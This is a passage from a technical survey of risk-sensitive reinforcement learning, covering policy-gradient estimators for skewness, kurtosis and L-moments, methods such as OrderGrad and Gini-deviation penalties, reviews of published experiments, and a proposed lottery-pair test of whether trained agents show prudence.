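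∇E[G] = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t. The log-probability gradients average to zero, so adding a constant to every weight leaves the expected update unchanged. Agents usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return of the other episodes, to reduce noise.

### Weighting episodes by local utility

To improve a smooth objective on the whole return distribution, the agent replaces the weight G with h(G), where h is the objective's local utility under the current policy. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (Carrasco and Cholaquidis, 2026) derives this rule for bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice from a fixed list of options. It uses the influence function, which is the local utility shifted to average zero. The gradient rule doesn't require a concave objective,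 but the paper's performance guarantees require one that is concave in the mixture of options, which the third central moment is not.

The slopes of local utility given earlier lead to the following weights, where d = G − μ and constants are left out.

| Quantity to increase | Weight on an episode |
|---|---|
| Mean | d |
| Variance | d² |
| Third central moment | d³ − 3σ²d |
| Fourth central moment | d⁴ − 4m₃d |
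| CVaR at level α, with α-quantile q | min(G − q, 0)/α |
| Spectral measure with spectrum φ | −∫ φ(F(x)) dx, taken from G to the highest return |

The weight for the third moment is negative for returns up to 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and positive for returns up to 1.73 standard deviations below it. This term therefore makes moderately good episodes less likely and moderately bad ones more likely. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses between 1 and 0 after failing to draw 11, an agent that currently chooses 1 has μ = 2 and σ² = 9. With a = b = 0.1 and c = 0, the full weight is 3.5 for an episode that returns 1 and 4.2 for one that returns 0, so the gradient pushes the agent towards choosing 0, the dominated plan.

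A curved h also rules out a standard way to reduce noise. When the objective is the mean, the agent can ignore rewards that came before an action, because the action can't have affected them. With a curved h, the value of later rewards depends on the earlier ones, so each action's weight has to be computed from the whole return.

### Small batches

The weights contain the true mean and variance, which the agent doesn't know. If it plugs in the batch's own values, each episode affects the numbers it is compared with. For the variance, this only shrinks the expected gradient, by a factor of (1 − 1/n)² for a batch of n episodes. For the third moment, it also changes the direction. With n = 8 and the batch's average squared deviation in place of σ², the expected update is

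0.38 ∇m₃ − 0.66 σ² ∇μ.

The second term is an unintended penalty on the mean. In the example above, where b is 0.1 and σ² is 9, it cancels 59% of the objective's weight on the mean.

The agent can remove this bias by computing the mean and the usual unbiased estimate of the variance from the other n − 1 episodes, then multiplying that variance by n/(n − 1). Carrasco and Cholaquidis instead estimate the influence function from earlier rounds, and their bounds have a separate term for the resulting bias.

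Dividing by the batch's own standard deviation also changes the objective. GRPO, a common method for training language models, does this with the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt. If a response earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and a share ρ of responses is correct, the intended objective is ρ. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√ρ) instead. A small improvement on a problem with a 1% solve rate then counts about five times as much as the same improvement on a problem with a 50% solve rate.

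Small batches also limit the skewness that an agent can observe. The skewness of n equally weighted returns can't exceed

(n − 2)/√(n − 1)

in either direction. For n = 8, this is 2.27, and the corresponding limit on kurtosis is 6.14. A batch reaches both limits when one return differs from all the others, which are equal.

The earlier policy that returns 100 in 99% of episodes and a fixed lower amount in the rest has a skewness of −9.85. About 92% of batches of eight episodes never include the lower return, so their variance is zero and their skewness is undefined. Another 7% include it once and have a skewness of −2.27, whatever the size of the loss. A batch needs at least 100 episodes to have a skewness of −9.85.

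The fourth moment depends even more on rare outcomes. For exponentially distributed returns, the best 0.5% of episodes contribute more than half of the fourth moment, but 96% of batches of eight episodes contain none of them, and neither do 28% of batches of 256. An unbiased estimate is therefore too low in most batches and far too high in a few.

### Unbiased estimates of central moments

Differences between independent returns provide estimates that don't need the mean at all. Dufour and colleagues show that the mth central moment is the expected value of

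(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₂) … (X₀ − Xₘ),

where all the X's are independent draws from the same distribution. To see why, subtract the mean from every draw, which leaves the differences unchanged, and multiply out the brackets. Every term except X₀ᵐ contains at least one of the other draws to the first power only. That draw is independent of the rest and now has mean zero, so the term averages to zero.

This formula uses m + 1 draws. For the fourth moment, Dufour and colleagues also give one that uses only four:

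½(X₁ − X₂)⁴ − ¾(X₁ − X₂)²(X₃ − X₄)².

The agent gets an unbiased gradient by multiplying such an estimate by the sum of the log-probability gradients of the episodes used to compute it. It can average the result over many groups of episodes from the same batch.

The estimates are unbiased but noisy. For three draws from lottery A, the three-draw formula for the third moment, (X₁ − X₃)(X₁ − X₂)², gives 0 with probability 86%, −27 with probability 12% and +27 with probability 2%. Their probability-weighted average is the true third moment, −2.5. An estimate of the fourth moment can be negative, which is impossible for the moment itself.

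The method doesn't extend to standardised skewness and kurtosis, because both divide by a power of the standard deviation, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased.

### OrderGrad

OrderGrad replaces powers of the return with ranks. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, define the objective by taking k independent returns, sorting them from worst to best, and multiplying each by a fixed weight for its rank:

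J = E[ w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + wₖR₍ₖ₎ ].

If all the weight is on the lowest rank, J is the expected minimum of k draws. The third and fourth L-moments can also be written in this form, although the paper's list of rank weights doesn't include them. By definition, λ₃ uses groups of three with weights 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and λ₄ uses groups of four with weights −1/4, 3/4, −3/4 and 1/4.

The batch must contain more than k episodes. For each episode, OrderGrad averages the weighted sum over all groups of k that include the episode, then subtracts the average over all groups of k that don't. The second average is a baseline that doesn't depend on the episode, so subtracting it reduces noise without adding bias. The difference, multiplied by k, is the episode's weight in an ordinary policy gradient update.

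Suppose four episodes return 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the agent wants to increase λ₃:

| Return | Average over groups with it | Value of the group without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.33 | −0.78 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

The update makes the outstanding episode more likely and discourages the second-best one the most. Like the third moment, λ₃ rises when ordinary good returns fall, so the objective also needs enough weight on the mean and a penalty on spread.

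Parmas and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased for any fixed k and any rank weights. A counting formula gives the number of groups in which a return has a given rank, so the agent doesn't have to go through the groups one by one. With about 10,000 episodes, the calculation takes around a millisecond.

### Choosing the rank weights

A designer can combine several L-moments in a single objective by writing them all for groups of four:

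| | Worst | Second worst | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| λ₂ | −1/4 | −1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| λ₃ | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| λ₄ | −1/4 | 3/4 | −3/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each row by its desired weight and adding the rows gives the rank weights. For example, the mean minus 1.8λ₂ plus λ₃ minus 0.2λ₄ has rank weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it equals the expected minimum of four draws. The earlier spectrum φ(p) = 2.3 − 3.8p + 1.8p², which puts −1 on λ₂ and 0.3 on λ₃, gives rank weights of 0.575, 0.258, 0.092 and 0.075. If the rank weights are never negative and never increase from the worst return to the best, the same is true of the spectrum, so the agent is risk averse and never gains from making a return worse.

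The group size k is part of the objective. Parmas and colleagues show that weighting k returns by rank is equivalent to using a smooth spectrum, a mixture of k bell- or ramp-shaped curves. This spectrum is a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. Groups of four can therefore represent any weights on the first four L-moments exactly, but no finite group can reproduce CVaR's step-shaped spectrum.

To approximate CVaR at level 0.2, a designer might take the lowest of five returns. This objective is dually prudent, unlike CVaR, but its weight on λ₃ is only 1.43, compared with 2.40 for CVaR. Averaging the lowest two of ten raises the weight to 1.82. A larger k therefore approximates CVaR more closely but makes the gradient noisier. Parmas and colleagues confirmed this trade-off between bias and variance on a one-parameter problem where they could calculate the exact gradient of CVaR at level 0.2.

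Estimating the quantile in the CVaR weight from the same batch can make every weight zero, so the agent learns nothing. In a batch of eight, for example, the estimated 10% quantile is the lowest return, and no return falls below it. An expected minimum of several draws still gives a usable gradient in such a batch, but it is a different objective from CVaR.

### Experiments with OrderGrad

Parmas and colleagues tested a lower-tail objective on a simulated portfolio of three risky assets and cash, with cash limited to 10%. One asset had a high yield but a 10% chance per training episode of a crash, in which it lost 50% to 70% of its value in a day and then had smaller losses. Another asset gained value when the first crashed. An OrderGrad agent maximised an approximation of CVaR at level 0.2, while a REINFORCE agent maximised the mean. The chance of a crash rose to 35% in testing.

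The REINFORCE agent put 70% of its money in the high-yield asset, earned a mean return of 14.6%, and lost money in 35.3% of test episodes. The OrderGrad agent put 16% in that asset, earned a mean return of 10.7%, and lost money in 0.5% of episodes. The OrderGrad agent clearly avoided the left tail. But the comparison didn't include an agent with a variance penalty, which would also have had a reason to avoid this asset, so we can't tell whether the OrderGrad agent was avoiding negative skewness or just spread.

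The main experiments trained two language models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to solve maths problems. For each training problem, the model wrote eight responses, and each correct response earned a reward of 1. The main OrderGrad objective was the average of the best two rewards in a group of four. Parmas and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with an objective that used only the best reward in four. They then sampled 1,024 responses to each problem in five benchmarks and estimated the chance that at least one of a given number of responses was correct.

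| Model and training | 1 response | 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.310 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.411 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3-4B, best of 4 | 0.359 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-4B, best 2 of 4 | 0.415 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 0.224 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 0.423 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 4 | 0.388 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best 2 of 4 | 0.406 | 0.798 |
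| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with length penalty | 0.157 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best 2 of 4 with length penalty | 0.403 | 0.778 |

On the smaller model, the best-two objective did better than both alternatives. On the larger model, GRPO did better with a single response, and with 256 responses the two rank-based objectives were about equal.

The last two rows add a penalty on long responses. The GRPO version subtracted up to 0.2 from every response's reward in proportion to its length, and its solve rate collapsed. The OrderGrad version rewarded the best two responses in each group of four for correctness and penalised only the two longest for length. It kept nearly all of its solve rate, made responses much shorter and eliminated the extremely long ones.

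These experiments measure solve rate and length, not skewness or kurtosis. With rewards of 0 and 1, the solve rate ρ determines the whole reward distribution for a problem, so skewness cannot change independently of ρ. The chance that at least one of K responses is correct is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that its gradient is the gradient of ρ multiplied by K(1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻¹, so maximising this chance shifts training towards hard problems. For continuous rewards, the average of the best two of four equals the mean plus 1.2λ₂ minus 0.2λ₄. An agent maximising this average would seek spread and be neutral towards λ₃.

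The length penalty comes closer to controlling the shape of a distribution because it acts on the longest responses. But the experiment didn't separate changes in the shape of the length distribution from changes in its average. All the language-model runs also divided the weights by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, a step the proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover.

Parmas and colleagues also trained agents on three small video games. Averaging the top nine of ten returns gave the best results, and averaging fewer top returns made the agents explore for longer. In these experiments, the rank weights served mainly to encourage exploration. The top-nine objective puts a weight of −0.30 on λ₃, because a long left tail lowers the objective less when the worst return is left out.

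### Gini deviation in place of variance

Researchers had already replaced a moment with an L-moment at the second order. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed to penalise the Gini deviation of the return,

D = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|,

where X₁ and X₂ are two independent returns. This is λ₂ under another name. The variance has the same form but squares the difference:

σ² = ½ E(X₁ − X₂)².

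The Gini deviation and the mean both scale in proportion to the rewards, so the trade-off between them doesn't depend on the unit of reward. The variance scales with the square of the rewards, so changing the unit changes its trade-off with the mean, and large returns can dominate the gradient. Luo and colleagues note that shrinking the rewards doesn't solve this, because it also changes which policy is best.

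The paper's first test was a maze with a short route through a risky cell and a slightly longer safe route. Three methods that penalise the variance of the return performed worse when the reward at the goal was raised from 20 to 40, even though this doesn't change the variance of the safe route's return. The paper attributes this to the squared return in their gradients. Squaring the return's deviation from its mean instead avoids part of the problem, because it removes the effect of a constant shift, though not of a change in scale.

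In a simulated moon landing, a successful landing earned 100, and landing on the right half of the ground added a noisy reward with mean zero and standard deviation 90. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini agent earned about as much as an ordinary REINFORCE agent and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks with regions of noisy reward, the Gini agent earned more than the agents that penalised the variance of the return, and visited those regions less often.

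*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 gradient estimate was biased and replaces it with an unbiased one. Up to a constant, the weight for increasing D on an episode with return G is twice the average of max(G, G′) over the other returns G′ in the batch, minus G. Like OrderGrad, this estimate compares each episode only with the others.

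The same paper compared nine measures of spread. Variance-based penalties made training unstable, while the Gini deviation and the gap between the mean and CVaR gave consistently good results. The downside semideviation was competitive in several settings, so the prudent objective built from it can be practical to train, though the experiments didn't test for prudence.

### The case for L-moments at higher orders

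When rewards are multiplied by a constant, the variance of the return grows with the square of that constant, and the third and fourth central moments grow with its cube and fourth power. The L-moments λ₃ and λ₄ grow in proportion to the rewards, so a designer who uses L-moments can keep the same weights if the unit of reward changes.

L-moments are also easier to estimate. For exponentially distributed returns and large batches, estimating the third central moment to a given percentage error takes about 11 times as many episodes as estimating λ₃, and estimating the fourth takes about 17 times as many as estimating λ₄. This is because an episode's influence on these central moments grows with the cube or fourth power of its distance from the mean, but its influence on L-moments grows only in proportion to that distance. L-moments don't help when a batch contains no rare outcomes, and an objective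 built from them still can't guarantee ordinary prudence.

None of these experiments trained an agent to increase λ₃ or reduce λ₄. Luo and colleagues (2023) added only symmetric noise. The risky cell in their maze gave rewards of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the other tasks used normal noise. Penalising spread was enough for an agent to learn to avoid this noise. A direct test would offer two risky routes whose return distributions are mirror images about the same mean. Their variance and Gini deviation would be equal, so an agent that penalises only spread would value them equally. An agent that also rewards λ₃ should learn to take the route with the long right tail.

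## What trained policies have been shown to do

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only one reinforcement learning study, *Moments Matter*, that puts skewness or kurtosis into the training signal. Other experiments train agents on spectral measures, utilities or quantile weights, and mostly report average returns, CVaR or success rates.

### Penalising skewness and kurtosis in PPO

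*Moments Matter* changes PPO's advantage estimate, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The agent's distributional critic is a network that predicts the return distribution. One version subtracts a multiple of the predicted skewness from the advantage, and another subtracts a multiple of the predicted kurtosis.

The study trained each agent ten times on four movement tasks from the Brax physics simulator. To measure stability, it updated a policy with many different batches of data, recorded the return after each update, and took the standard deviation of those returns.

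| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Distributional critic only | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

With the kurtosis penalty, the spread fell from 799 to 196 in Walker2D but rose from 265 to 413 in HalfCheetah. According to the paper, PPO's ordinary critic already tracks returns well in HalfCheetah, so there is less to correct, but four tasks are too few to test this explanation properly.

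These figures are standard deviations across updates. They don't measure the skewness or kurtosis of the returns a finished policy collects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalties changed either one.

The skewness penalty also has the wrong sign for prudence. Because it uses signed skewness, it lowers the advantage when the predicted return has a long right tail and raises it when the return has a long left tail. With a weight of 1, it would add 1.79 for lottery A and subtract 0.36 for lottery B, the prudent choice. The paper's stated aim is to discourage asymmetry in general, partly because very good outliers are also hard to learn from. A penalty on the absolute value of skewness would fit that aim better.

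There is a further problem with the formula as printed. The penalty depends only on the state, although the paper defines the critic for a state and an action together. In a plain policy gradient, a term b(s) that depends only on the state has no expected effect, because

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The penalty can still affect PPO in other ways:

- PPO makes several passes over each batch and limits how far an action's probability can move. Which limit applies depends on the sign of the advantage, and the penalty can change that sign. The cancellation therefore holds only for the first step.
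- Many implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation within a batch. If the original advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty varies independently across states with a standard deviation of 2, the division shrinks the original signal by 55%. Weaker updates could narrow the spread by themselves, though PPO's optimiser may scale them back up.
- If the code also uses the penalised advantages to train the critic, the penalty enters the values of later states. It then affects the choice between actions that lead to different states.
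- If the code uses the distribution for the state and action together, the penalty doesn't cancel at all.

A simple control would shuffle the penalties among the states in each batch. If the spread narrows just as much, the predicted shape of the return isn't what makes training more stable.

### Spectral agents on their own measures

An agent trained on a spectral measure should score at least as well on that measure as agents trained on others. Moghimi and Ku tested this for QR-SRM, their algorithm for static spectral measures. In an option-trading task, they trained separate agents on the mean, CVaR at level 0.6, and CVaR at level 0.2, and each agent scored best on its own measure. Agents trained at lower levels exercised the option sooner.

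The second task was trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average. The next table compares seven QR-SRM agents. The "three-part mixture" weights the mean by 0.5, CVaR at level 0.6 by 0.3, and CVaR at level 0.1 by 0.2.

| Training objective | Score on that objective | Best score among the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 (exponential) |
| CVaR at 0.2 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
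| Exponential, k = 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 (tied with CVaR at 0.2) |
| Expected minimum of 2 draws | 0.46 | 0.48 (half mean, half CVaR at 0.2) |
| Three-part mixture | 0.40 | 0.40 (tied with half mean, half CVaR at 0.2) |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 (three-part mixture) |

Two agents had the best score outright, two tied for it, and three missed it by 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the variation between training runs. The objectives therefore worked roughly as intended, but several of them produced policies whose scores barely differed.

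Moghimi and Ku don't report skewness, but their scores provide some evidence about it. The mean minus the expected minimum of two draws is λ₂, the L-moment that measures spread, so we can compare each policy's lower tail with that of a normal distribution with the same λ₂. Here, "the shortcut" means the method that applies CVaR to the future return at every decision.

| Agent | Mean | λ₂ | Worst half, distance below mean | Worst fifth, distance below mean | Worst fifth if returns were normal |
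|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral QR-SRM | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.48 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Training on CVaR at level 0.2 cut the spread of returns, λ₂, by almost three quarters. Relative to the spread, the worst fifth of returns was about as far below the mean as before (2.9 times λ₂, against 2.8). CVaR at this level puts a weight of +2.4 on λ₃, the L-moment for asymmetry, but the agent seems to have improved its score mainly by reducing spread.

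The shortcut agent had the same λ₂ and a shorter left tail. The two CVaR agents hardly differ in the worst half of their returns, but they differ by 0.20 in the worst fifth, well above the rounding error. Because CVaR at level 0.5 ignores λ₃, this gap probably reflects asymmetry more than tail weight. It is the clearest sign of a third-order difference in these benchmarks, and it favours the method that optimises neither the static nor the nested measure. But it comes from a single task, and the shortcut agent also had a lower mean.

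In a simulated moon landing with wind, however, the agent trained on CVaR at level 0.2 scored worse on that measure (−13.5) than the risk-neutral agent (−8.1) and the agent trained on an equal mix of the mean and CVaR (−2.9). Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to CVaR ignoring good outcomes. But the standard deviations between runs were 15 to 21, so a few more runs could change the ranking.

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing trained agents with reference solutions from dynamic programming. The agents trade to offset the risk of a financial contract, in problems small enough to solve this way. Direct policy search came within 2% of the reference solutions, and each risk preference led to a different hedge. This is good evidence that the agents optimised their objectives, although different hedges can produce the same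 skewness.

### Actor-critic agents

In their later paper, Moghimi and Ku train actor-critic agents on an objective that gives a weight of 0.2 to the mean and 0.8 to CVaR at level 0.2. The agents control simulated robots in tasks with random penalties. The table gives CVaR at level 0.2, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert one. AC agents sample actions from a learned distribution, while TD3 agents choose a single action in each state.

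| Task | AC, risk-neutral | AC, mean-CVaR | TD3, risk-neutral | TD3, mean-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 89.1 | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| Hopper | 104.6 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Walker2D | 85.1 | 84.8 | 67.0 | 93.6 |

The risk-averse objective helped in four of the six comparisons. In Hopper, the risk-neutral AC agent had the best CVaR and the best mean.

Results on these tasks can't distinguish an aversion to left tails from an aversion to low or variable returns. In HalfCheetah, for example, each step above a certain speed has a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. This lowers the mean reward by 7 per step, so even a risk-neutral agent has a reason to slow down. The penalty on a single fast step has a skewness of −2.67, but the total over 200 fast steps has a skewness of only −0.19 because the penalties are independent.

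Moghimi and Ku also trained agents on fixed datasets. In a portfolio of US shares, gold and cash, the agent trained on pure CVaR at level 0.2 scored 22.7 on that measure over the training period, while an agent trained on a mixture of CVaR and the mean, with a weight of 0.2 on the mean, scored 28.6. In the later test period, pure CVaR scored higher, at 33.2 against 30.7. The standard deviations across runs ranged from 16 to 48, so neither difference is reliable. The pure CVaR agent varied more between runs in both periods, which fits the paper's explanation that a little weight on the mean stabilises training.

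In an HIV treatment simulator, the TD3 agent trained on a mean-CVaR objective had a mean score of 100.3 and a CVaR of 53.8 at level 0.1. An agent that used the shortcut with the same objective had a mean of 87.9 and a CVaR of 30.8, but it also used a different underlying algorithm, so the timing of the risk measure may not explain the whole gap.

### The agent with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep reinforcement learning agent that receives its stock, the reward accumulated so far, as an input. They can change its behaviour after training by changing the initial stock.

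In one experiment, an agent on a small grid maximised CVaR. It could go to a safe cell with a reward of 1, or to a cell with a reward of 3 by passing through a neighbouring cell that gave a reward of −2 with probability 1/2. At low CVaR levels it mostly went to the safe cell, and at higher levels it took the risky route more often. The paper shows histograms of the returns from 30 trained agents, with 200 episodes each.

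This choice involves little third-order risk. Before discounting, the risky route returns 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its skewness is zero and it never returns less than the safe route. With the discount factor of 0.997, the risky route's worse outcome is 0.988 and the safe route returns 0.994. The agent's apparent caution at low levels therefore depends on a difference of 0.006.

Another experiment trained the agent to maximise the average of its best returns. At the most risk-seeking setting, it went down a column of three cells that each gave a reward of 1.5 with probability 1/2. It received the highest possible return in about 1/8 of episodes and no reward in only about 3%, although the two outcomes would be equally likely if it always followed the whole column. Once a cell had given no reward, the agent could no longer reach its target, so it rated all actions equally and chose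 at random. Some of those random moves led to cells with a guaranteed reward.

If we calculate the skewness of the return without discounting, this behaviour gives about +0.18, whereas always going down gives 0. The slight right skew is a side effect of how the agent breaks ties.

In the third type of experiment, the agent aimed for a specified return, and the error was the average distance from it. In the video game Pong, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 for targets between −4 and 2. For a target of 4, the agent reached only 2.26. These results show that one trained agent can aim for many different returns, but the average distance from a target does not measure skewness.

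The utility functions in these three types of experiment were min(x, 0), max(x, 0) and −|x|. None has a convex derivative, so none is prudent at every level of return. The agent can maximise the expectation of other utility functions, and giving it a prudent one would be a simple extension.

### Quantile weights in navigation

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, use a wider range of quantile weights than the CVaR family provides. Their agents steer a simulated boat through currents and obstacles, and a simulated drone through a cluttered room. During training, the agent draws random weights for the quantiles at each decision and picks the action with the highest weighted average.

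The network doesn't receive the weights as an input, so it doesn't learn a separate policy for each profile. The weights become more equal during training, and the paper proves that their effect on the learned values vanishes. They therefore serve as exploration for an agent that ends up close to risk-neutral.

The trained agent then uses a cautious rule. For each action, it finds the worst weighted average over all weights within a distance ρ of equal weights, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By a standard duality result, this worst case equals

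max over k > 0 of { −(1/k) ln E(e^(−kX)) − ρ/k }.

The first term is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility, which is prudent and temperate for every k. If one lottery dominates another at any order, its certainty equivalent is at least as high for every k, so its maximum over k is at least as high too. The rule therefore respects third- and fourth-order dominance, unlike nearly all distortion risk measures. Its rankings don't depend on the unit of reward. Wang and Wu's theorem doesn't apply to the rule because the rule's weights depend on the sizes of the outcomes as well as their ranks.

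In the boat experiments, however, ρ was only 0.005. For small ρ, the rule is approximately

μ − √(2ρ) σ + (ρ/3) σ × skewness,

so its weight on σ is 0.1 and its weight on σ × skewness is 0.0017. It would prefer lottery B to lottery A by about 0.004. The agent also applies the rule separately at each state, to the return still to come, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the return of the whole episode.

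In the hardest boat setting, the new training method raised the success rate under risk-neutral deployment from 73.3% to 82.7%. Adding the cautious rule raised it to 86.7%, but that second gain is only six more successes in 150 layouts and could easily be chance. With the drone, the rule made almost no difference (84.3% against 84.0%). The study measured success, collisions, time, energy and average reward, none of which shows whether the rule changed the skewness or kurtosis of the return.

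### Skewness and kurtosis in published results

The same search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gives a number for the skewness or kurtosis of a trained policy's returns, though two describe asymmetry in words.

*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the profits of a standard hedging rule, not those of the trained agent, as widely spread and strongly skewed to the left over 10,000 test episodes. The PPO agent closely matched a better hedge, although its objective had no term for skewness.

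*LiveOption* (2026) tested language models that trade options. Their returns were skewed to the right, with 38 unusually large gains and 5 unusually large losses, but every model's median return was negative in both tasks. No objective specified this shape. Buying options often produces it, because the buyer risks a small premium for a rare large payoff.

Other studies report the mean and one or two measures of spread or tail risk. *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) gives the mean and variance for a simulated humanoid, and *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) gives the mean, standard deviation and CVaR over 10,000 price paths. Calculating skewness from the same episodes would take almost no extra computation.

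A variance penalty can also improve the lower tail, so such an improvement isn't evidence of a third-order preference. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to plan spacecraft inspections with a penalty on variance alone. As the penalty increased, the variance of the return fell from 42.3 to 20.2 and the worst decile rose from −1.21 to 2.42.

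The decile rose from 1.56 to 0.94 standard deviations below the mean. The left tail may not have become shorter, however, because the decile doesn't reflect severe losses once they occur less than one time in ten.

### A test with lottery pairs

A more direct test would turn pairs A/B and C/D into one-step episodes in which the agent picks one of two actions and receives an outcome drawn from the corresponding lottery. Luo and colleagues tested second-order risk in a similar way, by counting how often an agent ended up on the side without random rewards. The rate was above 80% with several of their measures of spread but stayed below 60% with the standard deviation.

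Risk-neutral and variance-only agents are essential controls. Both are indifferent between the lotteries in each pair, so their choices depend on chance. To prevent this, the designer can add 0.05 to every outcome of one lottery, then repeat the training with the bonus on the other. The controls should choose whichever lottery has the bonus. An agent that chooses B both times values B's better shape at more than 0.05.

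The next table gives the correct choices without a bonus or discounting. In the two-stage version, the agent learns its starting amount first.

| Objective | A/B, one stage | A/B, two stages | C/D, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, or mean minus variance | either | either | either |
| Static CVaR at 0.5 | A | A | D |
| Nested CVaR at 0.5 | A | B | D |
| Static CVaR at 0.1 | B | B | C |
| Expected minimum of 4 draws | B | B | D |
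| Mean plus third central moment | B | B | either |
| Exponential utility | B | B | C |

Changing the timing distinguishes nested measures from static ones. The shortcut makes the same choices as the static measure here, so distinguishing those two requires a second decision, as in option W.

Changing the scale of the outcomes distinguishes other objectives. With exponential utility and k = 1, B is worth 0.43 more than A, and C is worth 0.09 more than D. If all outcomes are a tenth as large, B's advantage falls to 0.0005, so a tiny error can reverse the choice. Under a spectral measure, the advantage would fall only tenfold. The bonus should therefore shrink with the outcomes.

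A single pair of lotteries isn't enough to establish a risk attitude. In *Structural Estimation of Higher Order Risk Attitudes*, Lau and Yoo (2022) studied 123 people, varying the probabilities in such pairs while keeping the prizes fixed. Their average subject was prudent at low and high incomes but neutral in between, and temperate at low incomes but intemperate at high ones. Just counting prudent and temperate choices would hide this pattern.

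The same could happen with an agent whose local utility changes with its return distribution. The test should therefore also add different constants to the outcomes, make the loss rarer and larger, and reverse the direction of the risk. Reversing the direction can catch an agent with a strong dislike of kurtosis. In each version, the designer can measure the strength of the preference, as well as its direction, by raising the bonus on the less preferred lottery until the agent switches.

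### How many episodes it takes

In these small environments, the trained agent's choice can be observed directly, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent training runs. If agents had no preference and picked at random, there would be about a 0.1% chance that all ten runs favoured B, and about a 1% chance that at least nine did.

In larger environments, the designer has to estimate the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. If returns are close to normal, the standard errors from n episodes are about

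√(6/n) for skewness and √(24/n) for kurtosis.

With 200 episodes of normally distributed returns, the standard errors of sample skewness and kurtosis are about 0.17 and 0.35. An 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two policies at the 5% significance level requires about 15.7 v/d² episodes per policy, where v is 6 for skewness and 24 for kurtosis. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes about 9,400 episodes per policy for skewness and 37,700 for kurtosis.

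Many more episodes are needed when returns have a long tail. For exponentially distributed returns, v is 72 for skewness and 8,064 for kurtosis. Detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 113,000 episodes per policy for skewness and 12.7 million for kurtosis. Detecting a difference of 1 in kurtosis is more realistic and takes about 127,000 episodes per policy.

The 10,000 test episodes in the hedging studies would be enough to detect a modest difference in skewness if returns are nearly normal, but not if they have a long tail. A million episodes from one trained agent would give a precise estimate of that agent's skewness, but only more training runs can show whether the same objective would produce similar skewness again.

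### Finding the cause of a wrong choice

If an agent trained to be prudent picks A, the cause may be the objective, the critic or the optimisation. The lotteries have known probabilities, so the designer can check each separately.

Calculating the objective's exact value for both lotteries shows which one ranks higher. Static CVaR at level 0.5, for example, ranks A higher, so an agent trained on it is correct to pick A. If the designer wants the agent to pick the other lottery, more training or a better network won't help, and the objective has to change.

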